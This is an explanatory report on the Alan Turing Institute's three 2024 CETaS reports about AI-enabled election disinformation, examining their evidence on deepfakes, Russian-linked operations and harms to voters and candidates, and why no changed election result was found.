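# The Alan Turing Institute's CETaS reports on AI in the 2024 elections

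## The three reports and how they gathered evidence

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In 2024 it published three reports on the use of AI to mislead voters, all led by Sam Stockwell, a research associate at the centre. The May report covered the threat to the coming UK general election, the September report covered that summer's UK, French and European Parliament elections, and the November report covered the US presidential election and long-term recommendations for the UK. In January 2025, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any 2024 election result, though there were signs of indirect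 damage to democratic life.

All three titles begin with the words *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or a vote, often covertly, and it is AI-enabled when the people behind it use AI to make or spread their material. Most of this material comes from generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from a prompt. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is such content spread without that intent, for instance by a voter who believes a deepfake is real and shares it.

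### Why 2024 raised fears

About 4 billion people in more than 60 countries were eligible to vote in 2024, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), an article in which CETaS presented its work to Australian readers. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) later reported that more than 2 billion voted. Generative AI tools came into wide use in the same months, letting almost anyone make fake pictures, video and audio by typing a request. This helped both hostile governments and members of the public, who had never before been able to make a convincing forgery of a politician.

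Early cases added to concern about AI in elections. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes a fake Joe Biden who urged Americans not to vote, and deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president before the island's January election. Microsoft traced the Taiwanese material to an operation based in China and called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated content to influence a foreign election. TechInformed reported that fake audio of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, had circulated on X since October 2023, and that some of the clips drew 1.5 million views. In a May 2024 YouGov poll, cited in UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't*, 49% of respondents expected deepfake videos of politicians to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the general election.

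Stockwell later told MPs that what people had feared most was a single, very sophisticated deepfake, released a few days before the polls opened, that would destroy a candidate's reputation (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Authors, dates and coverage

CETaS originally planned two publications, in May and September, and added the November report later. The author lists below come from Stockwell's own citations and two secondary accounts. The account used for the May report is That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024), a personal blog post, and the one used for November is Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by an Australian law firm.

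| Published | Title after the shared opening words | Authors | Elections covered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | *The Threat to the UK General Election* | Sam Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton, Katie Bishop | National elections worldwide from January 2023 | Survey of elections, case studies, existing literature, expert input |
| September 2024 | *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* | Sam Stockwell | UK, France, European Parliament | Count of viral cases |
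| November 2024 | *Safeguarding Future Elections* | Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall, Kieran | US presidential election, with other major elections of the year | Catalogue of cases, commissioned tracking of three deepfakes |

### The May report: 19 elections out of 112

Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) covered the May report on 29 May, five weeks before the 4 July election. Stockwell and his three co-authors had started work on the report well before Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the election. They drew on past cases, published research and the views of specialists in AI, cybersecurity and political science.

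Their central figure came from a survey of national elections around the world. *Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024) reports that of 112 national elections "taking place since January 2023 or forthcoming in 2024", 19 (17%) had suffered AI-enabled interference. Alexander Babuta, its co-author, was the director of CETaS.

The total of 112 includes "forthcoming" elections, which had had less opportunity to suffer interference, or none. TechInformed left out "forthcoming" and wrote of 112 elections since January 2023, which makes AI interference look rarer than it was. Stockwell and Babuta do not say how many of the 112 had already taken place, but a rough estimate is possible. The survey spans 24 months, 17 of which had passed by the end of May 2024. If the elections were spread evenly over the period, about 79 had taken place, and 19 out of 79 is 24%. The share would be 21% if 90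 had taken place, and 27% if 70 had.

The CETaS article in The Strategist refers to the UK and "18 other elections" since January 2023. This suggests that the 19 included the UK general election, which had not yet taken place. The fakes of Starmer would have been enough reason to count it. Any election not yet held has to be removed from both numbers for the share to be meaningful, and removing the UK alone lowers the estimate to 18 in 79, or 23%. If most of the 19 had already taken place, a fair estimate is between a fifth and a quarter.

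Even the corrected share does not reflect scale, because an election counts among the 19 whether it had one fake recording or a campaign lasting several months. The other 93 include any election for which nobody had published a finding, and in a small country with few fact-checkers, the lack of a published finding is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### The timeline of threats

Stockwell and his co-authors sorted the threats into three kinds. Campaign threats are attempts to change how people vote or what they think of a candidate or issue. Information threats confuse voters and lower the quality of what they read, leading them to doubt the outcome. Infrastructure threats target the people and systems that run the election. Examples include AI-written phishing emails to election officials and "hack and leak" operations, in which attackers steal and publish documents.

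They then used recent elections and academic literature to place these threats on the election calendar, and estimated when there would still be time to intervene.

- **Before polling day:** smears against candidates, false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, and disinformation meant to shape attitudes on a particular issue, in the account given by The Independent.
- **During the polling period:** deepfake attacks, fake news articles, and false information about how, where and when to vote.
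- **After the vote:** false declarations of a winner before the results are out, and deepfakes and bots alleging fraud.

The first part of the timeline proved largely accurate in Britain. Members of the public made deepfakes of candidates saying things they had not said, and a Russian-linked network published AI-written news articles about the war in Ukraine. There was less to report on the later stages. Writing to Parliament six months after the election, Stockwell still listed voter suppression by deepfake and fabricated evidence of ballot fraud as future risks. By November 2025, however, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) listed attempts to manipulate results by reducing turnout among the ways people had misused AI in that year's elections.

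### The comparison with expected results

The May report judged whether interference had mattered by comparing results with expectations, though the accounts again differ slightly. Stockwell and Babuta write of limited evidence that AI had prevented a candidate from winning "compared with the expected result", while TechInformed reports no clear evidence that results differed significantly from polling data. The first test is very coarse, because it would miss a fake that took eight points from a front-runner but left them ahead. The comparison with polling data is only slightly finer.

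The reason is ordinary polling error. For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a party's share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error for a party near 50% is about 3.1 percentage points either way. In a two-candidate race, the margin on the lead is twice as large, about 6.2 points, because every point one candidate loses goes to the other.

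Suppose candidate A would have beaten candidate B by 50.3% to 49.7%, but a deepfake moves one voter in 200 from A to B. B then wins by 50.2% to 49.8%. In a race with 30 million voters, that is 150,000 people. Each candidate's share has moved by only half a point, about a sixth of the polls' margin of error, so no analyst looking at the polls would see anything odd. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would take a sample of about 38,400 people. That figure assumes the pollsters reached a truly random sample and guessed turnout correctly, since a larger sample doesn't correct errors in either.

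Comparing the result with polls also detects only shifts that came too late for pollsters to record. If a fake spreads three weeks before the vote and changes minds, later polls will already include its effect, and the result will match them. The comparison can also wrongly suggest that AI had an effect, since a result may differ greatly from the polls for reasons unrelated to AI.

Any real effect was probably small. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a meta-analysis by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. It also cites an eight-month experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political adverts each, with minimal impact. These experiments tested campaigning, not forgery, so they don't establish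 how much deepfakes affect votes. They do give a rough idea of the size of effect to expect, which is far too small for the CETaS comparison to detect. The May finding therefore rules out an AI-driven landslide in the elections surveyed, but provides almost no evidence about close races.

### The September count of viral cases

For the September report, Stockwell switched from counting elections to counting viral cases. Each case was one confirmed piece or campaign of AI disinformation that spread widely. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported 16 cases in the UK election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.

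Stockwell describes the UK work as close monitoring of "open-source literature", meaning material anyone can read. For example, the written evidence cites news investigations in which ABC News in Australia exposed Facebook pages with pro-Russian content, the BBC found a network of X accounts that smeared politicians with deepfakes, and Channel 4 News uncovered deepfake pornography of female politicians. CETaS researchers also read the comments beneath political posts and saw users asking whether what they were watching was real.

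It is unclear exactly which period the counts cover. The IET's account gives June and July 2024, but Stockwell told MPs in 2026 that the 16 cases came from "the whole campaign period". Sunak called the election on 22 May, so a count that began on 1 June would miss the first ten days of the campaign. It would include only the last few days of campaigning for the European Parliament elections, held from 6 to 9 June, but all of the French campaign, which was called on 9 June. If the count covered only June and July, the combined figure of 11 is a better guide to France than to the rest of the EU.

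The terms "viral" and "confirmed" raise a similar problem. Stockwell did not tell Parliament, in his written or oral evidence, the minimum number of views or shares that made a case viral, or who had to confirm it and how. The total depends heavily on both. Some clips of Starmer had 1.5 million views and would count as viral by any standard. Some of the Russian-linked articles reached tens of thousands of people after pro-Russian influencers shared them, and whether they count depends on the threshold. Because requiring confirmation leaves out every fake that was good enough or obscure enough to go unchallenged, the 16 is best read as a minimum.

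Much online manipulation also fell outside the count because it did not need generative AI. Most of the bot activity investigators found around the UK election was astroturfing, which uses many fake accounts to make a view or candidate look more popular than it is. The operators flooded posts with thousands of fake comments, a technique much older than deepfakes.

### The November analysis of the US campaign

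The November report grouped the American material by type, including smears of candidates, bot networks, fake news sites, invented celebrity endorsements, parodies that spread without their labels, and real events that people wrongly dismissed as AI fakes. CETaS also commissioned a data-tracking analysis of three of the most prominent deepfakes, among them a parody of Kamala Harris and an altered picture of a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the analysts identified the ten most influential accounts that shared a fake, checked them for signs of automation, and looked at what drove the peaks in its spread. Human influencers and news outlets contributed more to the spread than bots did.

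This was the strongest evidence in the series on how fakes spread, because it followed individual items from account to account. But it rests on three examples, chosen for their prominence, and a fake that spread quietly through small groups might behave differently. The report also appeared within eight days of the vote on 5 November, as UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) covered it on 13 November. That was too soon for detailed studies of who voted and why, so the report's finding on the US result could only mean that no effect was visible yet.

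### What open-source monitoring misses

Researchers who rely on public material cannot see private messages. A fake that passes through family and neighbourhood groups on an encrypted service such as WhatsApp leaves no public trace until someone reports it. Researchers outside the platforms also cannot see the data a platform holds on a public post, such as which users its algorithm showed the post to, how many of them live in a marginal seat, and how long they watched. Platforms have been sharing less data. Marianna Spring, the BBC's social media investigations correspondent, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that Facebook had bought CrowdTangle, an effective tool for seeing what people were sharing, and then shut it down. Stockwell has asked for better access to platform data, arguing that researchers cannot properly assess the most serious voter-targeting without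 it.

Spring had tried to get round the problem in 2024 by setting up "undercover voters", fictional users modelled on survey data, and watching what the platforms recommended to them. She saw quite a lot of disinformation at local level, often about particular candidates. Open-source monitoring is weakest at that level, and Stockwell makes the same point about local and regional contests, which fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch.

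A count of known cases also lacks a denominator, so sixteen viral fakes could be a large or a tiny part of what voters saw. The Electoral Commission, the UK's regulator of elections and political finance, has since piloted a different method. Around recent local elections, it analysed 900,000 posts and found 10 that were cause for concern, Stockwell told MPs in May 2026. A fixed sample like this makes it possible to compare elections, though it too covers only posts that the Commission could collect.

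Other researchers had the same problem. In Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, a team describes spending several months trying to build a comprehensive database of AI in political communication. They found too little data to draw firm conclusions, and thought that calling 2024 the AI election that never happened was as rash as predicting a catastrophe had been.

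## Why the reports found no changed result

Members of the public made most of the 16 viral cases that CETaS counted in the UK campaign. In The Strategist, CETaS describes deepfakes in which candidates appeared to make controversial statements, often posted by users who said they were joking or trolling. Others may have wanted to help their party, or may have lost patience with conventional campaigning. The claims to be joking deserve some caution, since anyone caught spreading a forgery can easily call it satire.

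Foreign operations produced a smaller share. Stockwell told Parliament that networks linked to the Russian government ran Facebook pages that used xenophobic AI-generated images to promote pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. Another Russian-linked operation, CopyCop, published false articles about the war in Ukraine to confuse the British public and weaken support for military aid. It had strong connections to a disinformation network called Doppelganger, and it worked in stages:

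1. Operators pasted a real news story into an AI chatbot.
2. They had the chatbot rewrite the story to suit the network's aims.
3. They published the result as news.
4. Russian media influencers shared some of the articles, often hiding the source so that readers would assume a credible outlet had published them.

Many of the articles still contained the operators' prompts. Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee about one article, aimed at British readers, that included a reminder to the chatbot that Russia was good and Ukraine was bad. CETaS thinks these mistakes explain why the articles drew little engagement. But unknown websites rarely find many readers even when their articles contain no such mistakes, and CopyCop's work reached tens of thousands of people once influencers with existing audiences shared it. Which explanation is right matters for later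 elections, because operators can delete stray prompts much faster than they can build an audience.

### More fakes in the United States

CETaS found far more viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in the elections earlier in the year, though it still called the volume moderate. Gilbert + Tobin set out the main types:

- Smears of candidates were the most common. They showed politicians doing or saying controversial things that never happened.
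- Most of the large bot networks showed signs of foreign interference. Russian-linked bots concentrated on the war in Ukraine, while Chinese-linked bots spread conspiracy theories about the attempts on Trump's life. The Chinese-linked accounts also ran polls on campaign issues, which let them collect demographic information about American voters.
- Networks affiliated with Russia and Iran posed as American news outlets, sometimes with a hired actor as the presenter and sometimes with an AI-generated face and voice.
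- Invented endorsements, mostly by Americans, had Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King backing Trump.

After a suspected terror plot forced Taylor Swift to cancel concerts in Vienna, two accounts on X posted AI-generated images of her supposed support for Trump. One of them labelled its post satire. Trump posted screenshots the next day, 18 August, according to *Fake it off* (2024) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation. ISD's *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* counted 17.2 million views of "Swifties for Trump" material on X and TikTok. On 10 September Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and mentioned the AI images in her statement, so if the fakes had any political effect, it may have been to prompt that endorsement.

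For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) independently collected 231 deepfakes about the US election from May to December 2024, using an incident database, fact-checkers and Google Alerts. Trump appeared in 111 of them and Harris in 79. They set no popularity threshold, so their total can't be compared with the 16 British cases. By their daily figures, 149 of the 231 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, including 50 on 18 August. They connect the surge with the Democratic convention, which ran from 19 to 22 August. Trump's Swift post explains the peak at least as well, because it also came on 18 August and users had been replying to the original images with AI pictures of their own.

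The dataset contains no deepfake aimed solely at Democrats or solely at Republicans in the week before election day, the period that had worried people most before 2024. Fact-checkers may have missed some late fakes, but a widely shared one would have been hard for all of them to miss.

### How two of the tracked fakes spread

Gilbert + Tobin describe the results for two of the three US deepfakes in the tracking analysis.

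One was a spoof campaign advert by Christopher Kohls, a conservative creator known as "Mr Reagan". In it, an AI clone of Harris's voice calls Joe Biden senile and says she does not "know the first thing about running the country". Kohls marked his posts as parody, as Indicator's *Faked Up 11* notes. In late July Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video with his 192 million followers. According to SpaceDaily, Musk added a laughing emoji but no label, and only later made clear that it was satire. The video's spread peaked after Musk's post. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot.

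The other was an altered photograph. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press had photographed Secret Service agents surrounding Trump after the shooting on 13 July, all with neutral expressions. The next day a version in which they smile began to circulate, and users offered it as proof that someone had staged the attack. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports 5,340 mentions of "Secret Service" and "smiling" together in posts on X between 9 July and 8 August, with peaks of 2,541 on 14 July and 804 on 29 July. Meta's systems had wrongly applied the altered picture's fact-check to the real one, which set off a fresh round of posts, so the later peak probably had little to do with people believing the fake.

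Three US news providers and a fact-checking organisation were among the ten accounts that did most to spread the fake picture of smiling agents. All four made clear that it was fake, but CETaS concluded that such coverage had revived it. The evidence for this is weak, because a ranking by influence favours any outlet with a large following, and newsrooms tend to cover fakes that are already spreading. DFRLab's figures also show three times as many mentions of the picture on its first day, when users were passing it off as real, as on 29 July.

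The picture, one of the three "deepfakes", may be a photograph doctored with ordinary editing software rather than AI. An analysis with TrueMedia, a deepfake-detection tool, found substantial evidence of manipulation but could not determine whether someone had used generative AI.

### The explanation CETaS gives

Stockwell attributes the lack of a measurable effect mainly to low volume, as voters encountered far less AI-made disinformation than other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. He also argues that the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already, so the fakes deepened partisan divides without winning over undecided voters. CETaS adds that in the UK, older automated methods such as astroturfing played a larger part than generative AI.

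Ofcom's *UK General Election news and opinion-formation survey 2024* (2024) gives some support to the claim about volume. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of four waves between 19 June and 11 July. Asked about the previous week, 60% believed they had come across false or misleading information about the election. For deepfakes, 27% believed they had come across one and another 46% did not know. These figures are based on respondents' own judgements.

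The claim about audiences is harder to support because the tracking study identified the accounts that spread the Harris parody but not the people who watched it. Those accounts were certainly partisan, but Musk's 192 million followers must have included many people who were undecided or did not support Trump.

Even a fake that reaches only people who agree with it could affect a result by making them more eager to vote. *Don't Panic Yet* describes an eight-month advertising experiment that found small effects on turnout that were distinguishable from zero. The effects were much smaller than commentators often assume, but very few votes can decide a close race.

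### An independent review

Felix M. Simon and Sacha Altay wrote *Don't Panic Yet* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They agree with CETaS that AI had little influence on the 2024 results, but reason mainly from earlier research on persuasion. For an AI fake to change votes, somebody has to make it, voters have to see it, and it has to persuade them. Simon and Altay think most fakes fail at the second step, because attention is scarce. Spending on the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, and any fake had to compete for attention with everything that money bought.

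They also argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out, and plenty was already online before generative AI. The figures from Postiglione and colleagues fit this argument. Deepfakes received an average of 22,809 likes each in the week to 21 August, when they were most plentiful, compared with 60,978 at other times.

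On persuasion, Simon and Altay cite an experiment that removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. It found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people viewed the candidates. They also cite research showing that fact-checks correct false beliefs but barely change how people intend to vote. Believing a false claim may therefore not change many votes either.

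Most of this research tested conventional adverts, usually in the United States, and even before 2024 began the two authors had doubted that AI would swing elections. They acknowledge one exception, which is that conversations with chatbots have changed people's opinions on a range of topics in experiments, although the participants were paid volunteers who might not have had those conversations otherwise. The 2024 fakes were mostly pictures and clips that voters could not converse with, so their failure to move voters is weak evidence of what persuasive chatbots might do.

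Analysts at the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) were more worried. They judged that deepfakes had "almost certainly" had a more tangible effect on elections than other uses of generative AI, but this could be true even if all of these uses had very little effect. They challenge CETaS more seriously when they argue that a deepfake can do lasting damage to a politician's reputation without being believable, as long as enough people see it.

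### What the two surveys measured

Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This appears to conflict with the CETaS finding, but the figure almost certainly comes from McAfee (2024), a survey by a computer security company, where it covers only respondents who said they had seen a deepfake in the previous 60 days. That group was 63% of the Americans surveyed, so about 30% of all respondents said a deepfake had influenced their vote.

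Even 30% would be an extraordinary effect if it meant changed votes. But Fox Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* describes the answer as "some influence", which could include a Harris supporter who saw a deepfake of her and became more determined to vote for her. People are also poor judges of how they would have voted without seeing a particular deepfake. McAfee, which sells a deepfake detector, published the figures to promote its election toolkit.

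The British figure comes from a more careful survey. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked 1,403 UK adults whether they had come across six political deepfakes that had circulated, such as audio of Keir Starmer swearing at staff. They also asked about five they had invented, including audio of Starmer admitting to past cannabis use. On average, 9.1% said they recalled each deepfake that had circulated, and 3.5% said they recalled each invented one. The researchers used the difference, 5.7% after rounding, as their estimate of true recall.

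Stockwell told MPs that about 6% of voters could recall seeing a specific political deepfake during the campaign. The survey does not quite support this, because its fieldwork ran from 31 May to 5 June and missed the last four weeks before the vote. Its 5.7% figure is also an average across six fakes, so the share of people who saw at least one was higher. If the six had reached entirely separate audiences, about 34% of adults would have seen one, which puts the true share between 6% and 34%.

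Ofcom's 27% falls inside that range, but Ofcom did not use invented fakes to correct for false memories, which made up more than a third of what people claimed to recall in the Turing survey. On the other hand, Ofcom's figure leaves out anyone who saw a deepfake and took it for real. The uncertainty has continued since 2024. Cooke (2026) reported polling by the think tank Demos in which 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake.

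### How many voters would have had to switch

A simple calculation shows what these exposure figures can rule out. Suppose a share *e* of voters saw a deepfake, and a share *s* of those voters switched from the winning party to the runner-up because of it. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the winner's lead falls by

2 × *e* × *s*.

Labour beat the Conservatives by about 10 percentage points across the UK in 2024. The closest seat was Hendon in north London, which Labour won by 15 votes out of about 41,000. Eight Labour voters switching to the Conservatives would have reversed that result.

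If 6% of voters had seen a deepfake and 1% of them had switched from Labour to the Conservatives, Labour's national lead would have fallen by 0.12 points, too little to notice. In Hendon, the same rates would have moved about 25 voters, and the Conservatives would have won the seat by more than 30 votes. The table shows how much switching would have changed each result at different levels of exposure.

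| Share of voters who saw a deepfake | Share of them who must switch to erase Labour's national lead | Share of them who must switch to reverse Hendon |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (average for one fake, Sippy and colleagues) | 83% | about 1 in 300 |
| 27% (Ofcom) | 19% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 34% (six fakes with separate audiences) | 15% | about 1 in 1,700 |

These figures assume that exposure was even across the country and that everyone who switched moved in the same direction. In practice, fakes targeted both main parties, so some of their effects would have cancelled out, and even more people would have had to switch. Nothing in the research on persuasion suggests that a deepfake could make 15% of the people who saw it switch, let alone 83%. There is therefore good evidence that deepfakes did not change the national result.

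In Hendon, eight voters changing their minds could have changed the result, and no poll or count of viral cases could detect so small a shift. Nothing suggests that this happened, and one seat would not have changed the government, since Labour won more than 400 of the 650. But a lack of evidence that AI changed a result as close as Hendon's does not show that it had no effect. Press coverage of the September report blurred this distinction. The technology news site DIGIT wrote that there was no evidence AI had meaningfully affected the results, while IET wrote that AI "did not meaningfully impact" them. CETaS's research supports DIGIT's wording for every race, but it supports IET's only for contests with a comfortable margin.

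### Which AI tools the operators used

Much less is known about the tools used to make the fakes. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether Russian operators had favoured a particular platform, Stockwell said there was not enough evidence to tell. His impression was that they generally preferred freely available tools with weaker safety restrictions over tools from the most prominent companies.

"Freely available" AI tools can be open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model outside the developer's control. If a free chatbot or video generator on a company's website is closed, the company can refuse requests and ban users. Neither Stockwell's evidence to Parliament nor Gilbert + Tobin's account of the November report distinguishes between the two.

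Weak restrictions on an AI tool also do not indicate whether influence operators will use it. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024) cites Haiper, a London start-up whose AI tool reportedly lacked the strict limits on imitating public figures that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had introduced. But operators also used products from the largest companies. According to BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, Iranian campaigns accounted for three-quarters of the documented uses of Google's closed model Gemini in influence operations in 2024 and 2025, and some of that work targeted the US presidential election. In one US campaign that CETaS examined, the operators used specialised software that created fake profiles on X, wrote their content, and had them like and repost one another's posts.

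Closed models are probably overrepresented in the documented cases. Google can detect misuse of Gemini because every request passes through its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

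## The harms the reports did find

During the UK campaign, CETaS researchers saw online harassment of politicians spike when deepfakes targeted them, and they saw voters struggle to tell whether political posts were real. In *No anarchy in the UK* (2024), an Open Forum reprint of an article from The Strategist, Stockwell treated both as early signs of longer-term dangers: harassment could put people off standing for office, and voters could stop trusting what they read online. The CETaS data could not test these predictions.

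### Confusion about what was real

The evidence of confusion comes from comment sections, where users asked whether political clips were real. Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that some stayed unsure even after others had exposed a clip as fake, because it looked so realistic. Florence Eshalomi, the MP who chairs the committee, had just said that she once needed her staff to tell her a post was fake.

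Comments like these show that some people were confused, but not how many. Most viewers never comment, and Stockwell gave MPs no count. The comments also don't show that trust fell, since a user who asks whether a clip is real may just be sensibly cautious. To measure a fall in trust, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a campaign, then compare those who had seen deepfakes with those who had not.

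Voters had other reasons for distrust. In *The AI election that wasn't*, Margetts, the Turing Institute's director for public policy, cites a finding that 58% of people "almost never" trust politicians to tell the truth when in a tight corner, up 19 points from 2020. She also points to Rishi Sunak's claims about Labour's tax plans, which circulated widely even after Treasury officials had refuted them.

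Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, reported in 2026 that political misinformation had affected many people's trust in institutions such as the government and Parliament. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) gives the share as 48% of the public. Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* instead gives it as 48% of the 80% who were concerned about political misinformation, which would be about 38% of the public. Both figures are based on respondents' own judgments of how they were affected, and they cover all political misinformation, most of which needs no AI.

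### Real people and events dismissed as AI

Some voters mistook real things for fakes. Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate in the general election, had a profile picture that looked as if it had been edited with AI, and social media users wrongly concluded that he did not exist. Stockwell told Parliament that the rumour brought Matlock online abuse. In the United States, users claimed that Joe Biden's television address about leaving the presidential race was a deepfake, citing his supposedly unnatural skin colour, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

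In both cases people had looked for visual flaws, which is common advice for spotting deepfakes. Ordinary editing, make-up and studio lighting produce the same flaws, and real posts vastly outnumber fakes, so even a careful viewer will wrongly suspect many real posts. Suppose a voter catches nine fakes in ten and wrongly suspects one real post in a hundred. Among 900,000 posts containing 10 fakes, the voter would catch 9 and wrongly suspect about 9,000 real posts.

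Stockwell blames the Matlock rumour on exaggerated talk about AI and elections. That is plausible, but Reform UK had fielded many little-known candidates, and its opponents may have been ready to believe that some were invented. The harm to Matlock is well documented. The rumour probably did not affect the election, because the press coverage Stockwell cites dates from the week after the vote.

A more serious danger is that a politician caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Neither case is an example of this, because members of the public made the false accusations and the politicians gained nothing from them.

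### Parody mistaken for fact

A parody's label is usually in the text of the original post, so it disappears when somebody downloads and reposts the clip. Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of the Kamala Harris parody is the best-known case. CETaS was also concerned about realistic British parodies that contained misleading claims about the election. In *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, Carter reports only that some voters "could" take such claims as fact.

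Rosalynd Southern, a political communication researcher at the University of Liverpool, thinks that commentators exaggerated the threat by grouping jokes with deceptive deepfakes. Southern, in *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, gives three examples from the 2024 campaign:

- One clip had Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, calling his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman". It appeared to be the account holder's own impression of Streeting, spliced into a real interview, with no generative AI involved.
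- An audio clip from the day before the election had Streeting being rude to a voter. This too was a poor impression, and Streeting called it a "shallow fake".
- A video had Luke Akehurst, a Labour candidate, insulting the people of the constituency he hoped to represent. Someone had used AI to alter his mouth, but the voice was an obviously unserious impression.

Southern calls the Akehurst video a "dumbfake", a manipulated clip that is not believable and that its maker almost certainly did not expect anyone to believe. She criticises the BBC's reporting, which she says mixed deepfakes with dumbfakes and with "mash-ups", in which satirists rearrange a politician's real words. Her criticism also affects CETaS, because Stockwell's evidence to Parliament cites a BBC story about a "deepfake smear network" that targeted Streeting. If CETaS counted clips like these among its 16 viral cases, fewer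 than 16 involved AI.

Southern accepts the objection that a joke can still deceive. She gives the example of a fake audio clip of Keir Starmer swearing at an aide, posted by an account whose name and picture came from *The Simpsons*. Anyone who checked the account could see that the clip was a joke, but some news outlets initially reported it as real and then withdrew their stories. Southern thinks some readers probably saw the story but not the correction. If journalists believed the clip, some ordinary listeners surely did too.

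Researchers counting disinformation should leave out parodies or list them separately, but those studying voter confusion should include them, because a voter who takes a joke seriously is misled whatever its maker intended. A convincing impression can also do a politician as much damage as a cloned voice.

Better labels on AI-generated content would not solve the whole problem. Marianna Spring of the BBC told MPs in 2026 about AI-generated videos of supermarket shoppers talking about halal meat. Quite a few commenters wrote that they knew the videos were AI but agreed with them anyway.

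### Sexual deepfakes and abuse

On 1 July 2024, three days before the general election, Channel 4 News reported that people had made deepfake pornography of leading British politicians. Many of those targeted said they felt distressed and "sick", according to Stockwell. Such images can humiliate a woman even when every viewer knows they are fake. The harm they cause is the best established in the CETaS reports, because the images existed and the women described their effect.

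Deepfakes also provoked abuse from other users. Stockwell told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that fakes had led to violent comments about some of the MPs they depicted. A spike in abuse just after a fake appears is reasonable evidence that the fake contributed, but how much it contributed is harder to judge because politicians receive abuse throughout a campaign.

Margetts is more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether AI had generated any of the abuse. This is consistent with CETaS's claim that AI fakes provoked people to write abuse themselves. She also reports that female candidates in the May 2024 local elections told the Electoral Commission that online threats were getting worse.

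Stockwell warns that further cases may have a "chilling effect", making women less willing to stand. In Turing Institute research cited by Margetts, 77% of women were uncomfortable expressing political opinions online, a far higher share than among men who experienced similar levels of abuse. This makes the warning credible, but it does not show that deepfakes caused the discomfort or that anyone decided against standing because of them. The 2024 election could provide little evidence, because nominations had closed more than three weeks before Channel 4 News published its story. To test the warning, researchers would need to interview people who considered standing at a later election and chose not to.

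CETaS concluded that AI fakes in the United States had probably reinforced existing prejudices, including discriminatory views of women. It also found AI-generated falsehoods about candidates for local office, who may have no staff to help them respond.

### AI images without labels

UK law requires online campaign material to carry a digital imprint, a notice of who is behind it. Campaigners do not have to disclose that they edited the material or made it with AI. Stockwell argues that this could confuse voters about whether an advert is authentic. For example, a party could legally publish an AI-generated picture of a hospital queue that never existed, as long as the advert carried an imprint with the party's name.

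There is less evidence for this harm than for the others. Stockwell's written evidence to Parliament gives no example of a British party using unlabelled AI images in 2024. The clearest case is from the United States, where Donald Trump circulated AI-generated pictures during the campaign. In November 2025, however, Stockwell wrote that the actions of some political parties were making the misuse of AI in elections worse.

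Climate campaigners used a deepfake of Fiona Bruce, the presenter of the BBC's *Question Time*, to complain that the election debates had neglected the environment. CETaS listed the clip among the beneficial uses of AI in the campaign because the campaigners had clearly labelled it as a parody.

### The effect of alarm about AI

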